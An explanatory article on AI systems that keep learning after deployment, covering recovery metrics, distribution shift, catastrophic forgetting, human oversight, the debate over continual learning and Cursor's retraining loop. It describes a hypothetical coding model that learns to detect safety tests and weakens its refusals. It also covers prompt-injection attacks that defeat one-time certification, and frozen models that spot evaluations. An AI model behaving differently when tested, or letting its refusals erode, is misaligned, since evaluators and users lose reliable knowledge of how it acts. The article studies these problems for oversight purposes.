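# Automated systems that keep learning: recovery from failure and human oversight

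## What recovery, adaptation and human oversight mean

An automated system that keeps learning continues to change its behaviour after it is put into use. Ordinary software changes only when someone installs a new version, but machine-learning systems can change in other ways. This is useful because conditions change, and a system that doesn't adapt slowly gets worse at its job. Researchers use the term continual learning for changes in a system's behaviour that come from new experience after deployment, without training it again from scratch. People who rely on such a system also need it back quickly when it breaks, and they need to be able to check it, correct it and stop it. Most of the vocabulary for those two needs comes from engineers and philosophers who were thinking of systems whose behaviour stays fixed.

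A hospital alarm for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, illustrates these terms. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a statistical formula that calculates a risk score from a patient's record. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients flagged on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after. The number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. After its nurses complained, the University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020.

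### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances that the designers foresaw. A robust sepsis alarm still works despite a missing blood test, a mistyped temperature or an ordinary flu season. Resilience is the ability to keep working or recover when disturbances occur, including ones nobody foresaw, such as a new disease that fills the wards in a month.

People use the word "resilience" loosely. David Woods (2015), an engineer at Ohio State University, identified four meanings: returning to normal after a shock, robustness, stretching when a surprise tests the system's limits, and staying adaptable over the long run as conditions change. He is mainly interested in the third, which he calls graceful extensibility. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), Woods contrasts it with brittleness, the sudden collapse of performance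 when events push a system beyond what it can handle. His example of graceful extensibility is an emergency department after a mass-casualty accident. Staff work faster but also change how they work, bring in people and rooms from elsewhere, and change their priorities.

According to Woods, every system has such an edge because resources are finite and the world varies. The people in charge usually overestimate how far away it is. In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), Woods insists that the capacity to stretch has to exist before a surprise comes. He also cites a result from the physics of complex systems that tuning a system hard for known conditions raises its average performance but makes it more fragile to whatever the tuning left out.

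At the edge, current demands have used up all of a system's capacity to manoeuvre, and none remains for the next event. Woods calls this saturation. The quantity to watch is therefore spare capacity relative to present and coming demands. In the sepsis case, nurses' attention was scarce, and responding to the alarm took more of it in the weeks when they had least to spare. This would have been a problem even if every alert had been right. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so nobody can tell from their count whether the model had become worse or the patients had become sicker. With elective surgery cancelled, the remaining patients were certainly sicker on average.

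Michigan fell back on what doctors and nurses could see for themselves. A fallback is the simpler system, procedure or person that takes over when the main system fails. Here, people did all the adapting. Woods goes further and calls this kind of rescue a fundamentally human capability. He is generalising from emergency rooms, space mission control and the engineers who keep websites running, and his claim may not hold in future.

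### Why repair time counts as much as failure rate

Reliability engineers have a standard measure for the share of time a system works:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF, the mean time between failures, is the average time a system runs from one failure to the next. MTTR, the mean time to repair, is the average time it takes to get the system working again. A system that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair has an availability of 1,000/1,010, or 99.0%. If the repair takes one hour instead, availability rises to 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%, and downtime over a year falls from about 87 hours to about 9.

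Making failures ten times rarer, while each still takes 10 hours to fix, gives 10,000/10,010, which is exactly the same 99.9%. Only the ratio of the time between failures to the repair time matters. This helps when failures are hard to predict, because people can work on repair without knowing what will break. The quickest repair is often a rollback, which means replacing the current version with a known-good one, an earlier version that worked. Someone must have kept that version and know that it was good.

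The formula makes a system look more available than it is. It gives "inherent" availability, which counts only active repair work as downtime, according to IEEE, the engineers' professional body. NASA's *Availability What is it* lists preventive maintenance, waiting for supplies, and administrative delay among the things this leaves out. For a learning system, those omissions may well make up most of the outage, because somebody has to notice that the outputs have gone wrong, persuade others that it is a fault, and get permission to act. Switching off the sepsis alerts probably took little work, yet it happened three to four weeks after Michigan's first COVID-19 patient. The formula also treats a system as either up or down, so it can't describe a model that has become somewhat worse.

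Some direct evidence on AI systems comes from *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), a study of 150 incidents in systems built from several AI components. The mean repair time was 8.4 minutes where operators had at least three protective measures, such as automatic cut-offs between components and checks on output quality, and 28.7 minutes where they had only loosely organised monitoring. This comparison favours the protective measures, as noted in the study, because many real teams already do better than loosely organised monitoring.

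### Two ways for the world to move

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system receives and the data it was trained or tested on. It comes in two forms, which need different remedies.

In covariate shift, the inputs change while their meaning stays the same. When the hospital sends its elective-surgery patients home, for example, the alarm scores a ward full of very ill people. Statisticians write this as a change in P(x), the probability of meeting a given input x. In concept drift, the relation between input and right answer changes, which is written as a change in P(y|x), the probability of answer y given input x. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. If doctors start giving antibiotics to every feverish patient in a pandemic, the same order in the same record becomes a weaker sign of sepsis, and the old formula gives it too much weight.

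A hospital can detect a change in inputs the same day by comparing this week's records with those from training. It can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes only after someone has established which patients really had sepsis. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) classes both forms as component failures, along with wrong predictions and broken data formats.

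Pandemics change clinical data suddenly, but the change is usually more gradual. Clinical practice, billing codes and the way staff write their notes all evolve, so *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) recommends refitting models regularly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measured the effect of such changes by fitting a sepsis model to intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applying it to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 admissions, of whom about 11 would develop sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from its own period. That is a modest loss for nearly a decade, but it still affects patients, and it would not have been noticeable on any single day.

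### Four ways to adapt

The oldest remedy is scheduled retraining. The makers gather recent data, fit a new version, test it and install it. If they start from scratch each time, this is not continual learning in the strict sense. In 2022, Epic released a second sepsis model that each hospital system could refit to data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems. The new version gave a patient who would develop sepsis a higher score than one who would not 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the site, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version. Sites still differed widely. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed one of 37. Replacement is also slow. In August 2025, seven years after the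 first version came out, more than 100 organisations were still using that version.

A better average can hide a regression, which is a new version doing worse than a reference version on something that matters. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examined an update that added laboratory results to a hospital model's inputs. Patients who had no laboratory tests moved down the alert list. Of the visits in this group that led to admission, a list of the riskiest 20% of visits caught 18.8% under a retrained model used for comparison and 4.2% under the updated one, or roughly 38 visits instead of 167. Results for patients with tests improved slightly. Setting a separate threshold for each group repaired the loss, but finding it required examining the groups separately.

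Frequent retraining on live data shortens the cycle from years to days. *G-CAST* (2026) describes a shopping agent, a program that carries out tasks for its users. Its operators retrain it in rounds as demand changes. Each round produces a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour). The time from a new demand to an accepted model fell from about a week to two days. Automatic tests rejected three candidate checkpoints. The time people spent auditing the reward, the score that training pushes the model to raise, fell from about two person-days a round to 30 minutes. The operators count this as a saving, and it may be, but a less thorough audit would also take less time.

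Some systems update their weights during use. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reviews robots that adjust part of their network using recent experience and then discard the adjustment, so that the next task starts from the tested version. Other systems keep what they have learned, so the network in use changes after every task.

The last way leaves the weights unchanged. The system writes notes, examples or small programs into files and reads them later. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat these stores as a separate place where ability accumulates. They are easy to write, and people can read and edit them. A system with frozen weights still changes when its stores change. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot asks an expert for help when it is unsure and stores the correction.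 The researchers calibrated a threshold to hold task failures to a target rate, but each batch of stored corrections voids that guarantee, so they recalibrate every time. For recovery, *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends that operators keep versions of both memories and checkpoints, and be able to roll back either one separately.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares showing a model records of its own past attempts with also updating its weights. A language model with 9 billion weights worked through 109 tasks in four settings, including repairing one code library and fixing queries to one database. It was scored on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time without learning, 49.4% with the records, and 51.6% when its weights were updated as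 well. The records therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement, at least over task sequences this short. They also made the model less careful, and it often skipped inspecting the current task and checking its answer. Updating the weights partly corrected this.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Changing weights has a cost of its own. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network's weights are changed to learn something new. The mechanism is plain arithmetic. Each training step computes how the error on the new task B would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it:

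new weights = old weights − step size × slope of the error on B

The old task A does not appear in that line. A relied on the same weights, and nothing in the calculation prevents a step that helps B from ruining A. If a neural-network sepsis alarm had trained on its own patients every night through the spring of 2020, when elective surgery was cancelled, it would have seen few people recovering from operations and might have been poor at judging them when surgery resumed.

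Further training can undo safety training for the same reason. Late in training, developers teach a language model to refuse dangerous requests, and these refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does. Data used for further training, on medicine or programming for example, contain hardly any dangerous requests, so the model can stop refusing them without its training error rising. Hou and colleagues report that training models on a sequence of harmless new tasks in their TRACE benchmark weakened general ability, instruction-following and safety behaviour.

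Sources disagree about whether the old ability is really gone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the knowledge as destroyed and unrecoverable without retraining. Hou and colleagues cite work in which part of the loss was spurious, meaning that the knowledge survived but the model had stopped applying it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar finding for safety. After the model's refusals have weakened, a simple test on the network's internal signals can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. This is encouraging for repair, but it does not make the dangerous answers people receive any less harmful.

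Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, or by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Training the model on its own attempts, scored by a reward, also helps, compared with training it on texts from elsewhere. Hou and colleagues explain that, of the many ways to solve a new task, this kind of training tends to find one close to what the model already does. Because the model changes less, it forgets less, though it may still forget some of what it learned.

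### Where the overseer stands

Human oversight is people's ability to monitor, understand, correct, override and stop an automated system. The extent of that ability depends on their position in relation to the system.

A person may approve each action a system takes. The sepsis alarm can raise an alert on its own, but a clinician decides whether to give the drugs. A person may instead supervise, letting the system act and stepping in when something looks wrong, as Michigan did when it switched off the alerts. Or a person may approve only changes to the system, not its individual actions. *AEGIS*, a scheme for governing medical AI, tries this approach on a sepsis model that its operators update repeatedly. Software tests each new version on a fixed set of 4,067 patients, rejects any that catches fewer than 65% of the sepsis cases, and refers doubtful versions to clinicians.

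Requiring a person to approve each action gives the closest control but scales worst. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviewers judge less well when requests are too frequent or time is short, so overseers can become saturated too. A supervisor has to notice trouble in time and still know how to do the job, a skill that people can lose. Approving changes to the system takes the least effort, but it assumes that every change goes through approval. Routine operations can break that assumption. In the system described in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026), no new model reaches users without a person's approval, but during testing an automatic file migration replaced the weights in the middle of a run without any action by an operator.

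The presence of a person is little evidence that oversight works. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives credit for oversight only after evaluators have planted errors under a realistic workload and measured how many the reviewer catches. It gives no credit for a reviewer who cannot block or reverse the system's actions.

Philosophers reached a similar view from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" without defining it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts with the example of an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. This operator is in the loop but has no meaningful control. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

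They call the first one tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, in hypothetical circumstances as well as actual ones. Their example is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow in the background. It was tracking the wrong feature, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A sepsis alarm that relies on antibiotic orders has a similar weakness, because it may be detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, when its purpose is to warn the doctor earlier.

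The other condition, tracing, applies to anything the system does. At least one person who designs or uses the system must both understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them to account for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a failure of this condition in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commander is responsible, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon. The gap looks much the same when a software company builds a system and a ward nurse uses it.

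The conditions do not settle whose reasons count or how reliably a system must respond to them, and a system can satisfy both conditions while serving a bad purpose. They are hard for learning systems to meet, because tracing requires an understanding of the system as it is now.

If a hospital never changes its alarm, the alarm will eventually be fitted to patients the hospital no longer has. If the alarm learns every night instead, it is different each morning, and nobody has tested that version. Staff can restore the alarm or take responsibility for it only as far as they know what has changed.

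## Should a deployed model keep learning? Two opposing arguments

In January 2026 Fazl Barez, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued that a model which learns from its users is soon no longer the model that passed the safety tests. In June three researchers at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute in Canada argued nearly the opposite. They said that a system that stops learning on release becomes outdated as the world changes, so in many cases developers should never stop its learning. The disagreement is partly due to the different systems they discuss. Barez writes about large language models and the government institutes that test them for dangerous abilities, while the Alberta researchers write about systems that match drivers with passengers or suggest the next line of code.

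### A test result belongs to one set of weights

Barez's note for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), starts with current practice. Developers train a language model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. Conversations with users don't change the weights. To improve the model, the developer trains and tests a new version. People therefore use the same model that was tested, at least until the next release.

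Barez then imagines CodeBot, a programming assistant that passes its tests. It refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. The note describes three ways the test results could go out of date over the next six months.

One risk of continued learning is capability drift. Security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Nobody intended this, but the earlier finding that CodeBot had "limited capability" is no longer true.

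Continued learning can also weaken a model's refusals. When CodeBot refuses a request, some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If training rewards CodeBot for satisfying users, it also rewards CodeBot for giving in to these replies. Over thousands of conversations, CodeBot refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it.

In the last scenario, CodeBot learns to recognise tests. Testers' questions tend to be formal and systematic. If the model answers them more cautiously than ordinary questions, the tests no longer measure how it responds to the public.

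All this is hypothetical, but ordinary retraining on harmless data can already weaken refusals, as the previous section explained. The security company Irregular reports in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* that retraining during routine software maintenance can remove refusals.

Barez distinguishes sharply between learning in the weights and keeping notes. An operator can delete a harmful document from a model's files, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights. Operators can still roll back to an earlier checkpoint, but they lose everything the model has learned since. Rolling back works well after a sudden fault, but when refusals have eroded a little every day, it is hard to tell which checkpoint was the last good one.

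### How far the remedies exist

Barez proposes four remedies and admits that none is fully developed. Some are much closer to use than others.

Drift bounds would require a model to stay within a measured distance of the tested version, and to be tested again if it strays further. Distance between weights is easy to compute but of little use to a tester, since a small change in the weights may greatly change one behaviour. Distance in behaviour is more useful, and researchers can measure it for narrow systems. *ContinualDrive* (2026) scores successive updates of a driving planner, the software that chooses a car's path, against the version it started from, and counts the cases that got worse. Three earlier driving benchmarks and protocols did neither. Distance in behaviour is harder to measure for a general-purpose chatbot, which has no comparably short list of things it must do.

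Any competent operator can keep update logs. These record which data the model was trained on and when, which helps in choosing a checkpoint to restore, but they don't show what the model learned from the data.

The third remedy is to separate stable parts, which hold the safety behaviour, from changeable ones. This works today if the changeable part sits outside the original weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents whose weights stay frozen while a separate memory stores lessons after each task. The feedback ranges from a customer confirming that a problem is solved to the correct sequence of actions after a failure. In *Teaching AI to learn*, the news site Transformer describes another method, low-rank adaptation, in which developers train small extra layers on top of a frozen model. Removing the layers restores the original model exactly, but while they are in place they affect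 its answers, including its refusals.

Protecting safety behaviour inside a single network that keeps learning is much harder. Chan lists it as an open question in her February 2026 talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* She cites work suggesting that skills in a network share a broad foundation, so developers can't easily isolate one. But keeping the weights frozen limits what a system gains from experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) found that leading models often failed to reuse what they had learned on earlier tasks. Systems with dedicated memories did worse than models that simply kept their earlier experience in their input text.

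Continuous certification would replace a single approval with permanent monitoring, and regulators would see the model's behaviour in real time. Companies already monitor their services, but making permission to operate depend on the results would be a much bigger step. A working version, described below, exists in simulation.

### Four ways the world changes

The argument for continued learning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to earn more. In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) object to the usual practice of fixing the policy at release.

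Their claim covers what they call measurable deployment. The reward must keep arriving after release, and the world must be too complicated for the system to reach an optimal policy with the time, data and computing power it has. Checkers falls outside this, because researchers have solved the game and a perfect program has nothing left to learn. Where both conditions hold, no policy within reach is best in every situation, so the best systems keep adjusting. The paper lists four sources of change after release:

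- Action-induced change: the system alters its own surroundings. A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what its users like.
- Changes in the environment's dynamics: seasons turn, markets move and machines wear out, whatever the system does.
- Evolving goals: the people in charge want something different, perhaps because of a new safety rule.
- Emergent novelty: situations arise that no finite training could have covered, including rare disasters that the system treats as impossible.

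A fixed policy gets worse under these pressures until it falls below a standard people have set. They then retrain it, and it starts to get worse again.

The best evidence for letting a deployed model keep learning comes from the ride-hailing company Lyft. In 2021 it introduced a system that matches drivers with passengers and learns from the results in real time. Every match moves a driver across the city, which changes the problem the system has to solve. Lyft first ran switchback experiments, which allow a fair comparison by alternating between policies on live traffic. The new system let drivers complete millions of additional rides a year and brought in over $30 million in extra annual revenue. However, the stakes are low, since a bad match delays someone by only a few minutes.

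Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its makers collect users' reactions and update the model every 1.5 to 2 hours. After this training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. These figures show that training on users' reactions helped, but not how much of the gain required continual training, because one good round might have produced much of it.

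Robots are a third case, because policies trained in simulation often fail on real machines, where friction, lighting and delays differ. This is strong evidence for adapting after delivery but weaker evidence for adapting indefinitely, although joint wear is some reason to continue.

To isolate the effect, Behdin and colleagues built a toy problem, the Rusting Pendulum, in which a program must swing a hinged rod upright and hold it there while friction in the hinge grows. One copy of the program learned throughout 250,000 steps, while the other used frozen snapshots of the first, replaced every 30,000 steps. The snapshots eventually did as well as the learner on an ordinary pendulum but fell behind on the rusting one, because they had never learned to push hard enough. This pattern held across 30 runs. However, the experimenters chose how fast the hinge rusted, and the reward always measured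 exactly what they wanted.

### Whose signal, and whose decision

Each argument reveals a weakness in the other. Barez writes as though the test of a frozen model stays valid until the next release. The test still describes the weights correctly, but people care about how the model performs on current cases. The sepsis alarm in the previous section used a fixed formula, yet its alerts surged when the patients changed. Frozen models need retesting too, though changes in conditions usually come with some warning.

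The Canadians restrict their argument to deployments where the reward signal "exists and can be trusted", and give click-through rates, revenue and accepted suggestions as examples of reliable feedback. These signals reliably measure what users accept. In Barez's scenario, CodeBot's refusals weaken because it is trained on a signal of this kind. An acceptance rate doesn't measure the harm that malware later does to other people. A system can therefore meet every condition in the paper and improve steadily by its own measure while becoming less safe.

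Behdin and colleagues answer the safety objection by arguing that a fixed policy either decays or needs people to intervene, and that both carry risks. They recommend monitoring the system live and keeping a fallback policy ready, and point to a large body of research on safe reinforcement learning. This seems right for Lyft but is less convincing for language models, because some of the main methods need a precise mathematical description of the task and its limits. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 position paper that Barez co-wrote, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues note that two of these methods do not carry over cleanly to general-purpose models.

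A deeper disagreement is about who decides on an update. The Canadians think the ideal learner chooses when and how to change itself, and that waiting for human judgement holds it back. But for anyone accountable for the system, that wait is when oversight happens. The Canadians also advise engineers to treat checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts". Taken literally, this would leave operators with no known-good version to restore, so recovery would depend entirely on the fallback policy.

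### What retesting costs

The obvious compromise is to let the model learn and test it again after every update. The price follows from a short calculation. If a model fails in a fraction p of cases, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

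The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a single failure. A developer who replaces the model every five hours releases 4.8 versions a day and has to run 4.8 × 30,000 = 144,000 trials a day.

This covers one kind of failure. It also gives each version that fails exactly 1 time in 10,000 a 5% chance of passing, and there would be 1,752 versions a year. To keep the chance that even one such version passes in a year below 5%, the developer would need roughly 105,000 trials per version, or half a million a day.

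The cost of this testing depends on the trial. Cursor Tab could run 144,000 short, software-graded tests a day and add less than 0.04% to its traffic. If a person needed one minute to judge each answer, those tests would take 2,400 hours a day, or 300 people working eight-hour shifts. Testing an agent on jobs that last several hours costs far more. Developers also can't reach 30,000 independent trials by rewording a hundred questions, because a model that fails on one wording will probably fail on the others.

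When failures are common, a small increase is hard to detect. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) studies simulated robots that come too close to each other in 45% of episodes. Singh calculates that ruling out a rise of one percentage point takes about 22,942 episodes on average, whereas the experiment was limited to 40.

Personal models make the problem much worse. Chan asks her audience to imagine that every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. That would be 720,000 new versions a day and, at 30,000 trials per version, 21.6 billion trials a day.

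### What cheaper tests assume

A smaller test has to reuse evidence from earlier versions, which is reasonable only if small updates cause small changes in behaviour. Suppose a developer has shown that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, can tolerate 2 in 10,000, and knows that no update adds more than 1 in a million. The model could then go through 100 updates, or about three weeks at one every five hours, before the next full test. But the limit on each update is hard to establish, because measuring a difference of 1 in a million directly takes millions of trials.

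Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody can fully retest a general-purpose model after each update if it learns separately for every user. They propose running copies through long simulated histories before release, pausing the learning at intervals to test them. A monitor trained on the results would forecast how a deployed model will change. This relies on an assumption they call smoothness, that models with nearly identical starting points develop similarly. The assumption could fail if learning is chaotic, like the weather, where tiny initial differences soon lead to very different outcomes. A model might also settle into any of several lasting patterns of behaviour, while the simulations happen to reach only the harmless ones. Simulations can disprove smoothness, with a single pair of diverging runs, but cannot prove it. The researchers therefore suggest stopping a model from learning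 beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, and pausing or rolling back the learning when the monitor's forecasts fail.

Barez hopes for checks on the network's internal signals. If researchers had identified 50 signals that produce refusals, for example, software could check them after every batch of updates. This assumes that the signals keep their meaning as the weights change, and that they are the ones that matter. The work on weakened refusals described in the previous section gives reason for caution, because a check of the internal signals that mark harmful requests would have passed a model that had begun to comply with such requests.

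Metamorphic testing, another method that needs few resources, checks for consistency and doesn't require the right answers. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic law the same way by day and by night, even after the law changes. But a model can be consistently wrong. Chan says researchers had not yet applied such methods to continual learning, and doubts they would be enough.

Frequent testing also creates a problem, because a model that learns while testers question it is being trained on the test. Testers can avoid this by questioning a copy with learning switched off. But a developer who keeps only the versions that pass is still selecting for whatever makes a model pass, so the questions have to keep changing.

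### Why one certificate is not enough

More trials before release would not remove every risk. Inderjeet Singh, of Fujitsu Research of Europe, proves this for an attacker who can interfere with a system, for instance by planting instructions in documents that an agent reads. The theorem makes demanding assumptions. While the attacker waits, everything the tester observes must follow exactly the same probabilities as in an unattacked system. The attacker must see when the tester issues a certificate and keep access afterwards. The theorem also assumes that the tester can't withdraw the certificate and that nobody inspects the system after it is issued.

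The proof is simple. Until the certificate arrives, the attacked system and the clean one look the same, so any tester approves both equally often. Suppose the tester approves clean systems with probability at least 1 − γ, and approval permits H further tasks. If the failure rate is p without interference and v with it, the expected number of extra failures is at least

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

With 1,000 tasks, failure rates of 1% and 50%, and a 95% chance of approval, this comes to about 466 extra failures. A longer or better-designed test doesn't reduce the number unless it also rejects more clean systems.

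Singh tried this on a simulated banking agent. The agent passed assessment in all 48 test histories. Singh then continued each history twice, once with the attack on and once with it off. The agent violated its security goals in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack on, and in none of 191 with it off.

The proposed remedy is a certificate that can lapse. A monitor counts failures during use and permanently shuts the system down when the count is too high for the number of tasks. Over 24 planned tasks, average violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81, even though the attacker could see the monitor's rule and current reading. Part of this drop came from runs stopping early, after about 12 tasks on average. Per task completed, violations fell from 50% to roughly 31%. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack. It needs trustworthy records of failures and can't undo damage done before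 the alarm.

None of this requires the model to learn. The attacker works through the model's inputs, so a frozen model is also exposed, and Barez's "fixed point" is less secure than it seems. His scenario of a model that recognises tests doesn't depend on learning in use either, since Singh cites studies in which frozen models could often detect evaluations. For a system that learns honestly from ordinary users, the theorem describes a worst case that may never happen. The theorem still supports Barez's call for continuous certification and fits the Canadians' advice to keep validating after release.

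### Concessions, and practice in late 2026

Both sides make concessions. Behdin and colleagues accept that some deployments don't need continual learning, that rewards may be rare, late or misleading, and that a worn sensor can corrupt the signal. They also accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to learn. Barez grants that frozen models have obvious limits. A CodeBot trained in January has no information about a software library released in March, and it repeats a mistake however often a user corrects it. He also wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached leading models, and he thought it was still fairly far off.

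That was still broadly true in late 2026. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), several of them at Google DeepMind, describe current language models as largely static in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, and give catastrophic forgetting as the reason. On October 27, Google Research wrote in *The sleep framework* that deployed models "remain largely static" and introduced an experimental "sleep" phase for absorbing new facts. According to Transformer, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted that researchers would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026.

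A deployed product can keep learning even if its model's weights stay fixed. Pacchiardi and colleagues count learning within a conversation and through stored memories as forms of continual learning, and both are in wide use. They point out that safety behaviour already weakens over long conversations in some models. Barez's distinction between weights and notes is useful for repair, but learning can be risky even when it doesn't change the weights.

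Opinions differ on how soon deployed models will keep learning by updating their weights. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who has co-founded a company to build continual learners, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. People who train models for customers are more cautious. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) interviewed three researchers from smaller AI companies. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Zhang Yaqi's Chinese article on the interview, one of them, Charlie O'Neill, said that two common training methods cause forgetting after several hundred small updates. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but O'Neill said it adds little new knowledge.

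Faster developers avoid the problem by releasing new versions more often. O'Neill gave the example of Cursor's Composer, a coding model whose makers test a new version every five hours and release it if it has improved. The three researchers expect the usual interval between releases to shrink from three months to a week, then a day, then an hour. At one version an hour, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for each version would take 720,000 trials a day.

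## Cursor's Composer: a coding model retrained on its users every few hours

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. A programmer types a request, such as a short bug report, and the agent searches the project, runs commands and edits files. Composer is the company's own model for this work, trained mostly in simulation but also on how real users react to its answers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described this reinforcement learning (RL) method in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Users' reactions change Composer's weights several times a day, which makes it the nearest real counterpart to Barez's imaginary CodeBot.

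### One turn of the loop

The cycle starts with a checkpoint already in use, which Cursor serves to people who choose Auto, a setting that lets the company pick the model. Software in the editor records how they respond. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards. Training then adjusts all of the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Cursor runs its test suites on the new version to check for significant regressions, and deploys it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

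Most of the reward comes from implicit feedback, meaning what people do with an answer rather than how they rate it. Cursor keeps the formula secret. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, would not describe the reward signal in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, but mentioned looking for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response.

Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* gives examples of such signs. Cursor tracks what fraction of the agent's code is still in the user's project after fixed intervals. A language model also reads the user's next message for hints of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report. Cursor uses these measures to test the software around the model, so the training reward may differ in detail.

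Cursor has published a simplified reward for Tab, its older edit-prediction model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to show nothing otherwise, without anyone having to write a rule about when to interrupt.

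The main test suite, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the company's own engineers. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that a tracing tool links finished code back to the request that produced it, which gives a realistic question and a known solution. AI graders score the answers. Jain also concedes that some regressions get past the suite, because an answer can look correct to a grader and still be worse for a programmer to work with. Cursor looks for those regressions in live traffic, so some users encounter them before the company finds them.

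### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor keeps the retraining cycle to five hours because the method works best on data from the model being trained, which researchers call on-policy data. Data from any other model, including an earlier version of the same one, are off-policy.

The reason lies in how the training step estimates which way to move the weights:

slope of average reward = average of (reward × slope of the log-probability of the action)

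The average on the right is taken over the current model's actions. Suppose an old version answered one kind of request with a question half the time, and the new version does so a tenth of the time. Records from the old version then contain five times too many questions. Engineers can correct for this by weighting each record, but the estimate becomes noisy when the two versions differ a lot. Jackson and colleagues add that off-policy training makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

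Even fresh data from users are noisy. In a simulation, the model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times, and the trainer can compare the attempts. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt per request, and a bad one wastes that person's time as well as computing time. For this reason, Cassano told Sequoia Capital, the model has to be good before it starts training on users' reactions. It learns to reason and use tools in simulation, and training on those reactions refines the result.

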